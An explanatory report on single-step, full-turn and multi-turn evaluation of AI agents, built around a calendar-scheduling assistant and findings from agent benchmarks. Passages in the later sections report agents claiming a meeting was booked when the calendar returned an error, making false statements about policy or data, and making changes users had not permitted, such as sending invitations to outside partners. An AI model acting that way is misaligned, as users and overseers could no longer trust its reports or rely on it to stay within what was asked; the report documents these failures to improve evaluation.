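# Single-step, full-turn and multi-turn evaluation of AI agents: finding where an agent fails

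## What an agent does, and the three levels at which it can be tested

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools. It takes an action, such as searching a calendar, running a command or editing a file, and looks at the result before taking the next one. Evaluating an agent means giving it a task under controlled conditions and grading how it does. Because an agent usually takes many actions, a test can cover one decision, everything the agent does in answer to one request, or a whole conversation with a user. The choice matters most after a failure, when someone has to work out which of, say, fifty actions caused the bad result, if any single one did.

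### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Other companies' agents work in much the same way. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a request to use a tool or a message for the user. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request, and then the user can respond.

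In one pass of the loop, called a *step*, the model reads what it has so far and produces one action, such as a tool call or a message. Models sometimes request several tools at once, which still counts as one step because the model decided once. A *turn* is everything the agent does between a user's message and its final reply to that message, and Bolin notes that it may contain hundreds of tool calls. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), a paper on grading tool-using agents, also ends a turn when the agent sends the user any message, including a request for clarification. A *conversation* is a series of turns, with memory and files carried over from each to the next.

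The *history* is everything the model receives before a step: instructions, messages, tool results and stored memory. *CM2* (2026), which presents a method for training such agents, formally defines it as every earlier turn in full plus everything so far in the current one. This definition is idealised for long conversations, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the prompt nears that limit, the software replaces older material with a summary, a process engineers call compaction. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the documentation for its agent toolkit, warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in this process.

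### A scheduling assistant

One example of an agent, adapted from LangChain's *Evaluating Deep Agents* (2025), is an assistant that manages one person's calendar. It has four tools. `find_meeting_times` looks for free slots, `schedule_meeting` creates or moves an event, `send_email` sends email, and `edit_file` writes to `memories.md`, a file of the user's preferences. The software copies that file into the prompt at the start of every turn.

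The user asks for half an hour with Priya tomorrow morning, and wants Priya told. The memory file is empty.

1. The model reads the instructions, the tool list and the request, and calls `find_meeting_times`. The calendar returns three slots: 8:30, 10:00 and 11:30.
2. With those slots now in the history, the model calls `schedule_meeting` for 8:30. The calendar confirms.
3. The model calls `send_email` with the details. The mail server accepts the message.
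4. The model calls no tool. It tells the user that the meeting is at 8:30 and that Priya knows.

That is four steps and one turn. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of the actions and what each one returned. The *final state* is what the run leaves behind, here an event in the calendar and an email in Priya's inbox. The reply can differ from the final state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked the flight but succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

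The user then writes that 8:30 is too early, and asks the assistant to move the meeting and never book anything before nine. The assistant takes four more steps: it writes the rule into `memories.md`, moves the meeting to 10:00, emails Priya the new time and replies to the user. It doesn't need to search for free slots because they are still in the history.

In the third message, the user asks for twenty minutes with Tom on Thursday, as early as possible. The search returns 8:00 and 9:30. This message doesn't rule out 8:00, but the rule from the second turn does, so the assistant gets it right only if it has that rule from the earlier messages or the memory file. It books 9:30 and replies, which brings the conversation to three turns and eleven steps.

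### How logs record it

Developers mostly see what agents do through logs, and logging tools have their own names for these units. In LangSmith, LangChain's commercial product for logging and evaluation, they are called runs, traces and threads. LangChain's *Observability concepts* defines a *run* as a single unit of work, such as a model call or a tool call. A *trace* collects the runs of one operation, and each turn gets its own trace. A *thread* links the traces of one conversation. Priya's meeting would therefore appear as one trace with at least seven runs, made up of four model calls and three tool calls, and the whole exchange would appear as a thread of three traces.

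Some accounts treat a run and a step as the same thing. *Agent observability powers agent evaluation* (Chase, 2026), for example, uses "run" for one model call with its input and output. Under the wider definition in the documentation, a step that uses a tool produces two runs, one for the model call and one for the tool call. The number of steps in a log is therefore the number of model calls.

Others divide the record at similar points. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a vendor-neutral standard still in development, has one operation for invoking an agent, another for executing a tool, and an identifier that links the parts of a conversation. AWS's *Evaluation Quickstart* groups its ready-made graders by session, trace and tool call. Those graders score recordings of what an agent has already done. In a recording, the entry for a model call can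 also hold the complete history that the model received, so a developer can rebuild the situation before that step and have the agent decide again or carry on from there.

### The three levels

LangChain set out the terms single-step, full-turn and multi-turn evaluation in two blog posts. The first, from December 2025, listed three ways to run an agent: for a single step, a full turn or multiple turns. In January 2026 Chase, a co-founder of the company, turned these into the three kinds of evaluation and matched them to runs, traces and threads. LangChain sells evaluation software and recommends it at the end of both posts, so its claim that good evaluation depends on detailed traces also helps sell the product, though the terms are just as useful without it.

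| Level | What stays fixed | What runs freely | What the grader judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | The whole history before one decision | One step | The action and its arguments |
| Full-turn | One user message, and the situation in which it arrives | Every step until the agent stops | The trajectory, the reply or the final state |
| Multi-turn | The starting situation, and a script or a brief for the user's side | Every turn of the conversation | The conversation and what it leaves behind |

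The *grader* is whatever decides whether the agent passed. It may be a few lines of code, another language model working from written criteria, or a person.

A single-step evaluation of the scheduling assistant could freeze the history just after the request for a meeting with Priya and let the model act once. The model passes if it calls `find_meeting_times` and fails if it goes straight to `schedule_meeting`. LangChain stops the agent before the chosen tool runs, so the test doesn't create any calendar events.

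A full-turn evaluation could start from the second message, with the first turn supplied as fixed history, and let the assistant work until it replies. When a user asks an agent to remember a preference, LangChain checks that the agent called `edit_file` on the memory file, that it told the user so, and that the file contains the preference, which may be missing even when the first two checks pass.

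The multi-turn version plays all three messages and checks when Tom's meeting is scheduled. It is awkward to script because if the assistant picks 10:00 for Priya in the first turn, the next scripted message, in which the user complains that the meeting is too early, makes no sense. The test can check the result after each turn and stop when the agent has left the expected path, or it can use a *user simulator*, a second language model that plays the user and responds to what the agent did.

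The name "single step" is older than "full turn" and "multi-turn". LangChain's tutorial *Evaluate an agent*, which was online by July 2024, already listed it next to "final response" and "trajectory". That list mixes how much of the agent runs with what the grader looks at. A full turn produces both a final response and a trajectory, and one test can grade both.

### A clash of names

Some research papers use "turn" in ways that contradict the definitions above. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose tools change over time, calls its procedure "Multi-turn Tool Invocation and Observation". The agent receives one task instruction, then calls tools in a loop until it gives its answer, with no further input from a user. In this report's terms, that is a full-turn evaluation, however many tools the agent calls.

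Other sources call each step a turn. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot agent, defines a turn as "a single LLM API call and its consequences" and says that one user message typically produces several. By that definition, the request about Priya took four turns. Even LangChain's own glossary uses the word inconsistently, defining a single step as running the loop "for only one turn".

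The mix-up can break a working agent. Anthropic's toolkit also counts each pass of the loop as a turn, and it lets developers cap the number of turns. A developer who sets the cap to two, expecting to allow two exchanges with the user, would cut the scheduling assistant off after it booked Priya's meeting but before it emailed her.

From here on, a turn runs from a user's message to the agent's final reply, and "multi-turn" means at least two user messages. When a study uses these terms differently, we classify it by the number of user messages.

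### What is in dispute

Nobody quoted so far thinks that one level is enough, but they differ over which deserves the most effort. About half of the test cases that LangChain wrote for four of its own agents were single-step, on the grounds that when an agent gets worse, it often gets worse at a particular decision. Anthropic found that checking for a set sequence of tool calls makes tests brittle, because agents keep finding valid routes that the test's designer had not thought of. Its advice is often to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Both companies are reporting what worked in-house, and neither measured how many failures each level caught or missed. Chase says that multi-turn tests, which cover whole conversations, are the least common kind because they are hard to write and hard to score automatically.

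The other dispute is over which level reliably shows where a failure began. A pass or fail at the end of a run tells a developer little about what went wrong. *TIDE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agents from their trajectories, argues that final success rates treat the whole process as a black box. LangChain's *Application-specific evaluation approaches* recommends single-step tests partly because they let a developer find the part that is failing. This works when the fault lies in the step being tested, but it may lie elsewhere.

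Suppose that in the second turn the assistant had written into `memories.md` that meetings *with Priya* must not start before nine, and that compaction had removed the user's original wording by the time the user asks about Tom. The assistant books Tom at 8:00. The user is right to be annoyed, but the model had a request for the earliest possible slot, a free slot at 8:00 and a note about somebody else, so 8:00 was a sensible choice. Chase describes a coding agent that makes mistakes in turn 11 because of a wrong assumption it saved to memory in turn 6. Someone reading only the log of turn 11 would see a reasonable tool call. In the scheduling example, one could blame the booking, the note or the compaction. If a developer corrects only the booking, Tom's meeting will move to 9:30, but the assistant will still book the next person at 8:00.

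## The case for testing one decision at a time

A developer who suspects a particular decision can check it most directly by putting the agent back in the same situation and seeing what it does. A single-step evaluation does this with one model call. It needs no working calendar or mail server, and if the agent fails, the developer already knows which decision to look at. LangChain's *Evaluating AI Agents at the Run, Trace, and Thread Level* (2026) gives similar reasons for the company's habit of making about half of its test cases single-step. It implies that this proportion holds for agent test suites in general but gives no figures from anyone else, so it is safer to read the proportion as one company's practice.

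Both LangChain and Chase compare these tests to unit tests, which check one small piece of a program in isolation. But ordinary code usually gives the same output for the same input, while a model given the same history may choose well on one run and badly on another, so passing a test once proves little.

### Building a test from a failure

Chase's method starts with a user's complaint. The developer finds the log of the bad run and the step where it went wrong, then saves everything the model received before that step as the fixed history of a new test.

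Suppose the scheduling assistant once responded to the request for a meeting with Priya by booking 9:00 without looking for free times, and Priya was busy. The test would go like this:

1. Load the history from just before the bad step: the standing instructions, the descriptions of the four tools, the empty memory file and the user's message.
2. Call the model once, with the settings the live agent uses, and stop before its chosen tool runs. LangChain's software has an option for this, `interrupt_before`.
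3. Read the tool call. As before, searching passes and booking straight away fails, but the search must also be for tomorrow morning.
4. Go back to the same history and repeat until there are *n* samples, then count the failures.

The settings in the second instruction matter because models normally choose their words with some randomness. A developer who turns the randomness off to make the test repeatable should expect the same action every time, so thirty samples give no more information than one. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports this effect in small models. Deleting a failed tool call from the history before retrying made them repeat the call more often, because the deletion restored the exact context that had produced it.

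A frozen history also allows controlled experiments, since the developer can change one thing in it and sample again. Gumaan compared histories with and without a record of a failed call. With the record included, the probability that the models would choose the failed call from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The same method can be used on the much larger models in commercial agents, but the numbers may differ because the models Gumaan tested had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

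Another option is to question the model about the history. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) froze thousands of decision points and asked eighteen systems to pick the next action from a list. They separately asked factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had worked. The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73–85% of the cases where they chose the wrong action. This suggests that most of these errors were bad decisions rather than misreadings, although the questions may have left out a fact that mattered.

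### How many samples to take

If the agent gets a decision wrong with probability *q*, it gets all *n* independent samples right with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If the error rate *q* is 0.1, one sample has a 10% chance of showing the error and ten samples have a 65% chance. Reaching 95% takes 29 samples (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4, rounded up). The number needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3/*q*. The exact number is 59 for an error rate of 5% and 299 for 1%.

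The same formula limits what a developer can conclude after a fix. If 29 new samples are all correct, an error rate of 10% or more is unlikely, but an agent that still has a 2% error rate would produce 29 correct samples more than half the time.

For the Priya test, collecting 29 samples takes 29 model calls. Running the whole four-step turn 29 times would take 116 model calls and 87 tool calls, and the calendar would need to be reset after each run. The difference is larger for decisions deep in long runs. Chase imagines an agent that picks the wrong tool at step 23 of 200. Twenty-nine full runs would take 5,800 model calls, and many of those runs might never reach that decision because the agent had already taken another route.

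Agents do change route between runs of the same task, often early. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times on each of six models, all now old. When two runs of the same task diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. The opening decisions of a turn are therefore also a sensible place to start sampling.

### An error that the final result hides

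Suppose the assistant calls `schedule_meeting` without searching first one time in ten. The calendar usually rejects the booking because the slot is taken. The assistant then reads the error, searches, books a free slot and emails Priya. The final state is correct, and the user doesn't know that the assistant initially skipped the search.

If the assistant repairs nine out of ten of these mistakes, only one turn in a hundred fails. Twenty-nine full-turn runs, graded by their result, then have about a 25% chance of showing any failure, while 29 samples of the first step have a 95% chance of showing the mistake. If a new version of the agent started making this mistake, its full-turn pass rate would drop from, say, 100% to 99%, which most teams would dismiss as noise. Checking the trajectory of each full-turn run would also reveal the premature booking, but it would still take 29 full runs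 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

The mistake matters even though the agent nearly always fixes it, because the fix depends on the calendar rejecting the slot. If the same assistant were connected to a calendar that accepts double bookings and sends invitations immediately, Priya would get an invitation she can't accept. LangChain notes more generally that a correct answer "can mask an unstable, inefficient, or risky execution path".

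Errors inside successful runs are common. In Fan, Ye and colleagues' *AgentProcessBench* (2026), people labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs. In the successful runs, 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps were incorrect, depending on the type of task.

Many such errors do little damage. Li, Krishnan and Padman measured the damage from each wrong choice in three simulated worlds by comparing the shortest way to finish before and after it. In two of the worlds, at least 77% of wrong choices added no more than one step, so a team that tracked down every hidden error would waste a lot of time. But in one of those two, a cooking game, 6% of the errors that followed a correct reading of the situation and 20% of those that followed a misreading made the task impossible to finish. The argument for sampling single steps is strongest where the agent can't take the action back, as when it sends an email,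 deletes a file or makes a payment.

### When more than one action is right

Chase considers single steps the easiest level to score automatically, because checking which tool the agent called is often enough. This works for the Priya test. Scoring gets harder when the arguments also matter, or when more than one tool would be acceptable.

The simplest grader compares the agent's action with one reference action and requires an exact match. It costs little to run and is consistent, but it fails many good answers. In Yagubyan's repeated runs, agents were fairly consistent in the tools they chose but much less so in the arguments they gave. Inconsistent tool choice was associated with failure, but inconsistent arguments had no significant relation to it, since many of the differences were in search terms or the phrasing of a message. A grader that required identical wording would therefore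 fail the agent for harmless differences. Some arguments do need to be right, and Yagubyan's definition of success covered details such as an email's recipient and a meeting's date.

Exact matching can even rank the worse of two agents higher. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate software through its screen, describes a situation with three possible actions: the one in the reference, an equally valid alternative and a mistake. Suppose one agent takes the reference action 60% of the time and the alternative 40%, while another takes the reference action 70% of the time and makes the mistake 30%. Exact matching gives the second agent the higher score, although the first never makes the mistake.

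The obvious fix is to accept several actions as correct at each step. *OpenCUA* (2025), a project on computer-use agents, did this by hand, listing several valid options for each step of its 100 test tasks. Such lists can miss valid actions that their writers didn't think of, and generating them by program doesn't fully solve the problem. Li, Krishnan and Padman computed their sets of correct actions from the information available to the agent. When they checked the choices marked wrong against the simulators' full state, between 5% and 42% were also optimal, depending on the system and the simulator.

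The problem gets worse as agents improve, because a strong agent makes few real errors and the grader's mistakes become a larger share of the errors it marks. For GPT-6.1, the strongest model in the study, the check cleared 34%, 64% and 96% of the supposed errors that followed a correct reading in the three simulators. In a customer-service benchmark, the same model lost marks for replying to the user when the reference action was to make a change, usually one the user had just confirmed. Such a reply could be an error or appropriate courtesy, depending on what the developer wants.

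A test built from a real failure can often avoid much of this by naming the forbidden action instead of the required one. The Priya test could fail the assistant only if it books before searching for free times, and pass everything else, including asking the user which Priya to invite. However, the test would also pass mistakes nobody thought to forbid, such as emailing Priya before there is a meeting. LangChain advises matching order strictly when correctness or safety depends on it, and searching for free times before booking is one of those cases.

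### How well models grade single steps

When code can't tell good actions from bad ones, developers usually have a language model, called a model judge, grade them instead. A model judge can handle harmless variation in wording, but it also makes errors.

Fan and colleagues compared twenty models' judgments of agent steps with their own human labels. The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps, and the strongest models tended to label incorrect steps as correct. The models were given the whole run, including what happened after each step, but a grader in a single-step evaluation doesn't have that later information.

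*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) tested judges under the stricter condition, showing them only the history and the step. Professional annotators then reviewed 1,131 steps that the judges had flagged as errors. About half of the flags were right and correctly explained, and a quarter were false alarms. For one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, false alarms fell from 41% of flags on its low reasoning setting to 16% on its high one. The annotators looked only at flagged steps in detail, so the study doesn't show how many errors the judges missed.

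Newer models have been better in one respect. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) took 30 runs from Fan and colleagues' benchmark and picked one wrong and one correct step from each. Given each step and the history before it, Claude Opus 5 flagged 20 of the 30 wrong steps and only 2 of the correct ones. Four other judges flagged 19 to 21 of the wrong steps, but also 7 to 9 of the correct ones. The labellers had seen how each run ended, so some of the missed errors may have been impossible to recognise at the time.

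Even Claude Opus 5's false alarms become a problem when a developer takes many samples. If they occurred at random at a rate of 2 in 30, 29 correct samples would produce at least one false alarm about 86% of the time, so somebody has to read the flagged samples before trusting the flags. Missed errors also raise the number of samples needed. If a judge catches two thirds of errors, it will flag a 10% error rate as 6.7%, and the developer will need 44 samples instead of 29 for a 95% chance of detecting at least one error. Taking more samples doesn't help if the judge can't recognise the particular kind of error.

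Giving the judge a reference answer can make its grading worse. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges grade whole lists of tool calls, with and without a correct list to compare against. Two of the strongest, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed less with the study's code-based grader when they could see the reference, because they marked down call sequences that did the same job in a different order. The code-based grader similarly penalised extra arguments that human reviewers thought harmless.

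Sometimes the judge never receives the action. In the pipeline that Xia and colleagues studied, the program that turned logs into text for the judge left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps appeared blank. Claude Opus 5 mostly declined to give a verdict on these. Another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged 20 of the 26 blank wrong steps but also 22 of the 27 blank correct ones, so its flags did not separate wrong steps from correct ones. A developer can guard against this by giving the program a step that consists only of a tool call and checking that the call appears in the output.

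### Changed tools and borrowed histories

Single-step tests break easily. If a developer renames `find_meeting_times`, the Priya test fails even though the assistant behaves as well as before. If a redesign merges searching and booking into one tool, the decision being tested no longer exists. Chase, who favours these tests, concedes that they go out of date quickly while an agent's tools are still changing, and says teams generally wait until the design has settled before writing them. That is reasonable for a mature product, but it leaves a team without these tests in the early months, when the agent is probably at its worst.

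A more serious objection is that many benchmarks use fixed histories written by a person or a different model, and the agent under test might never have got itself into those situations. The mismatch grows as the history gets longer. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026), which describes how to train one model on another's recorded runs, gives later steps less weight for this reason.

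The mismatch also affects graders. *IntentScore* (2026) presents a model that scores possible actions for a computer-use agent. On recorded steps, the model picked the better of two actions 97.5% of the time, but using it to choose a live agent's actions raised task success by only 6.9 points. This was partly because the live agent wrote longer and more varied commands than those in the recordings.

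Benchmark designers can draw test cases from two imperfect sources, and *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses both. In some of its cases, the agent follows a reference solution up to a certain step and then chooses for itself. This isolates one decision, but the history is tidy and the agent didn't write it. In others, the agent runs freely and fails, and a language model picks out the first bad step. These histories are realistic, but the model may pick the wrong step. Three models checked the resulting test cases, and the checks agreed with human judgement on 96 of 100 sampled cases.

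Chase's recipe mostly avoids the objection, because the history comes from the agent's own failure. The agent did reach that situation, so the test only has to establish whether it would make the same mistake there again. This no longer holds when the developer replaces the underlying model, because the saved histories come from the old model and the new one may reach the same decision by a different path or not at all. The defenders' best reply is to collect new histories after each major change and to rely on tests of early steps, where there is less saved history that might not fit the new model. But new histories have to come from complete runs, and somebody has to notice that one of those runs went wrong before the developer can turn the failed step into a test.

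## The case for judging the whole turn by its result

Full-turn evaluation can reveal a failure before anybody suspects a particular decision. The developer gives the agent a request, lets it work until it replies, and checks what it has done. In LangChain's guide *Agent Evaluation Readiness Checklist*, Moreira advises most teams to start with these tests because they give a baseline even while the agent's design is changing. If a developer merges the scheduling assistant's searching and booking tools, the single-step test for Priya's meeting breaks, but a test that looks for the meeting in the calendar still works.

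The main argument for grading results is that they are what the user asked for. Someone who wants half an hour with Priya needs a meeting at a time when both of them are free, and doesn't care which tools the assistant called to arrange it. Anthropic's point about valid routes that no test author foresaw also applies when the user has pasted Priya's free times into the request. The assistant can reasonably book the meeting without searching for those times, but a test that requires a search would mark this as a failure.

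The same argument applies to mistakes that the agent repairs. If the calendar rejects a booking and the assistant then finds a free slot, the user still gets the right meeting after a delay of a few seconds. Li, Krishnan and Padman's results suggest that many wrong choices do little damage, so a grader that counted every one would often penalise an agent for minor mistakes.

Moreira applies this reasoning to almost the same case as the Priya test: the grader should check whether the agent scheduled the meeting correctly, not whether it checked availability before creating the event. Although this seems to conflict with LangChain's advice to enforce the order of tool calls where safety depends on it, the rule about checking availability first exists to prevent double bookings and invitations that people can't accept. Both show up in someone's calendar or inbox, so a grader that checks those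 will catch them whenever they happen. It will miss only the cases where the agent books without checking and the slot happens to be free.

### The reply, the trajectory and the final state

A full-turn grader can look at the agent's reply, its trajectory or the final state, and the grade can depend on which it checks. Suppose the calendar service accepts the call to `schedule_meeting`, returns a confirmation, and then fails to save the event. The assistant emails Priya and tells the user that the meeting is at 8:30. The reply looks right, with the correct person and day and a sensible time. So does the trajectory, because the assistant searched, booked and emailed in a good order with good arguments. Single-step tests would pass too, since the model made a reasonable decision at each step. Only a grader that queries the calendar will find that there is no meeting.

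In a more common version, the model is at fault because it reports success even though the calendar returned an error. In both versions, the grader should follow Moreira's advice to ignore the claim that the meeting is scheduled and check that the event exists with the right time, attendees and description.

Two papers support this distrust of what agents say. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long sets of rules, found that the agent's own report was the least reliable part of the record. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of failures in simulated airline customer service were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

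Checking the final state isn't always enough, though. If the calendar has the meeting at 8:30 but the assistant tells the user it's at 9:30, the state is correct and the user still misses the meeting. If the user only asks when the next meeting with Priya is, a correct run changes nothing in the calendar, so a state check would pass an assistant that did nothing. The grader has to read the reply in that case, because the reply is the result.

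Grading the trajectory is useful even to people who care only about results, because it shows how much work the agent did. Moreira suggests dividing the number of steps the agent took by the number in an ideal run, and keeping that ratio separate from the pass or fail grade. If an assistant books Priya's meeting in eight steps instead of four, it still passes, but the developer can see that it is slow.

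### How τ-bench checks the final state

The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database, and a language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome for that task. Some tasks also require the agent's messages to include particular facts. Because the customer sends several messages, τ-bench is strictly a multi-turn evaluation, but the same check works on a single turn.

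The test's designers produce the correct outcome by running a reference list of tool calls. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent doesn't have to follow that list, and any route that leads to an equivalent database passes.

Comparing the whole calendar with a reference copy works when a task has exactly one acceptable outcome. Priya's meeting has three, because the user asked only for a time in the morning and three slots were free. The comparison would fail an assistant that chose either of the two slots not used in the reference copy. The designer could make the request more specific, or could write conditions that any good outcome meets: one new event tomorrow morning, half an hour long, with both people invited and no overlap with other events.

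*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, uses conditions like these for some of its tasks. It adds a telecom domain in which the agent helps a customer fix a phone. Each task combines small parts. Each part has a function that causes a problem (such as switching on airplane mode), one or more actions that solve it, and a check on the final state (such as whether the phone has service). A program confirmed that the checks passed only after all the solving actions, so an agent can't pass a task by doing nothing.

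Comparing the whole database with a reference catches any change the agent shouldn't have made, including changes nobody anticipated, but it also fails good outcomes that differ from the reference. Checking a list of conditions allows for different good outcomes but misses any damage the list doesn't cover.

Neither method makes a test hard. Keren and colleagues report that leading models have nearly reached the top score on τ²-bench. When they generated harder tasks for the same three domains, again grading only the final state, Gemini 3 Flash's success rates fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61.

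### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise how an agent does over repeated runs of the same task. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997, but its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

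Pass@k measures whether the agent can do the task at all. It is also the right measure for a product that makes several attempts and keeps the best, as a coding tool can when it has tests to pick out the working version. Repeated attempts don't suit the scheduling assistant, because five attempts at booking a meeting could send Priya five emails. Its users need to know whether it will work every time, which pass^k measures.

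Developers have to estimate both from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. This equals C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 5, the estimate is 56/252, or 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, but with so few runs that shortcut is too high on average.

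Benchmarks compute these figures for each task and average them, which can help show where an agent fails. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that DeepSWE-Preview, a coding agent, succeeded on 34.4% of first attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%. So in five attempts, the agent never solved about 47% of the tasks, always solved about 15%, and had mixed results on the remaining 37%.

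When an agent solves a task only some of the time, a developer can compare a successful run with a failed one and look for the decision that differed. If the agent never solves the task, there is no successful run to compare, and the task itself may be at fault. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task.

### Partial credit when a run fails

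The main objection to grading results is that a failing grade doesn't show where the run went wrong. If there is no meeting with Priya in the calendar, the assistant may have searched the wrong day, given up after an error, or stopped to ask the user a question. In a four-step turn, someone can find out by reading the log. But agents that operate a desktop computer can take hundreds of steps on one task, and if the grader checks only the finished file, an agent that fails at the start gets the same zero as one that fails just before the end.

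Defenders of result grading answer that a test can check intermediate results as well as the last one. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund should score higher than one that fails immediately.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale. It extends OSWorld, a widely used test of agents that work through a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. A language model divided the new benchmark's 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, which people then corrected. The researchers kept only tasks in which each subgoal depends on earlier ones, so the first feasible subgoal that an agent doesn't complete shows roughly where it failed.

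People then labelled every step of the recorded runs with the subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours. A reviewer labelled each task independently before seeing the annotator's work, and the two agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.85 and 0.99.

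Labelling every new run by hand would cost too much, so Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, matched the human verdict 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for the human reviewers. Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250. With roughly nine subgoals per task, a judge this accurate would still give at least one wrong verdict in about 42% of tasks if its errors were random, though they probably cluster in the harder tasks.

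The judge did much worse on the labels a developer would need to find the bad step. Wang and colleagues scored these with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false labels. The judge scored 74.7 on whether a step made progress, compared with 94.1 for the reviewers. It scored 61.9 on whether a subgoal was feasible, compared with 91.6 for the reviewers, and it rarely detected that something was impossible. So a model can currently identify with good accuracy which subgoals an agent completed, but not which of its steps helped.

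Knowing which subgoal failed therefore narrows the search for the mistake but doesn't locate it. Claude Sonnet 5 took an average of 28.7 steps on each feasible subgoal that it failed to complete. The developer still has to read all those steps, and the mistake may have come before them.

Partial credit can also change which agent looks better. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more of the feasible subgoals than Claude Opus 4.8 (93.1% versus 86.7%), but Opus completed every feasible subgoal in more of the tasks (77.7% versus 74.8%). Opus would be slightly better for a user who needs finished work, though a developer who wants the agent that comes closest to finishing the tasks it fails might choose Sol.

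Subgoals can also reintroduce path grading when they specify steps the agent must take. For example, a list that includes "search for free times" penalises an assistant that books from times the user supplied. Subgoals such as "the event exists" and "Priya has the right time" avoid this problem because they describe states of the world, which the agent can reach in any order.

### Passes that hide a fault

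A run can reach the correct final state and still include a mistake. In the original τ-bench paper, Yao and colleagues conceded that a pass is necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent could process the right return without first getting the customer's confirmation.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this happens. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each τ-bench task and had a GPT-5 judge look for six kinds of fault:

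- actions that broke the policy
- false statements about the policy
- false statements about data
- claims that didn't match what the agent had done
- disregard for the customer's wishes
- unanswered questions

At least one of these faults appeared in about 27% of GPT-5's passes and in up to 78% of Mistral's. Counting only passes without any of these faults cut GPT-5's pass^4 on the shop tasks from 0.58 to 0.24. Mistral had led Kimi on those tasks by 0.68 to 0.61, but now trailed it by 0.16 to 0.27. The researchers read all 131 flagged passes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 95% of them.

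These numbers are weaker evidence against result grading than they look. In the airline tasks, false statements about policy or data made up 35% of the faults for GPT-5, 55% for Mistral and 65% for Kimi. A customer who leaves with false information has received a bad result, so result grading should cover the reply as well as the database. The scoring also treats every fault as equally serious, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation.

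A stricter definition of a fault includes much smaller lapses. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) had a language model extract every explicit rule from the agent's instructions, then check runs from τ²-bench against them. In 48 of the 58 runs with a perfect score (83%), the agent broke at least one rule. Many of the violations were minor, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flights but lost marks partly for remarking that the new itinerary made more sense. The models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, were also old by then.

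*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counted only unauthorised changes and used no model judge. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each comes with a list of changes the user has permitted. In one, the user asks the agent to move a review to 11:00, and the agent moves it but also sends new invitations to outside partners. Across eleven models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also made a change outside the list. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question. The grader had no goal to check for these requests, so it counted every run as having met the goal. Without those tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

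Even 4.1% is a lot for an assistant that handles somebody's email every day. But these faults are visible in the results, because an unwanted invitation ends up in somebody's inbox. A grader that checks every change against a list of permitted ones will find it, whatever route the agent took.

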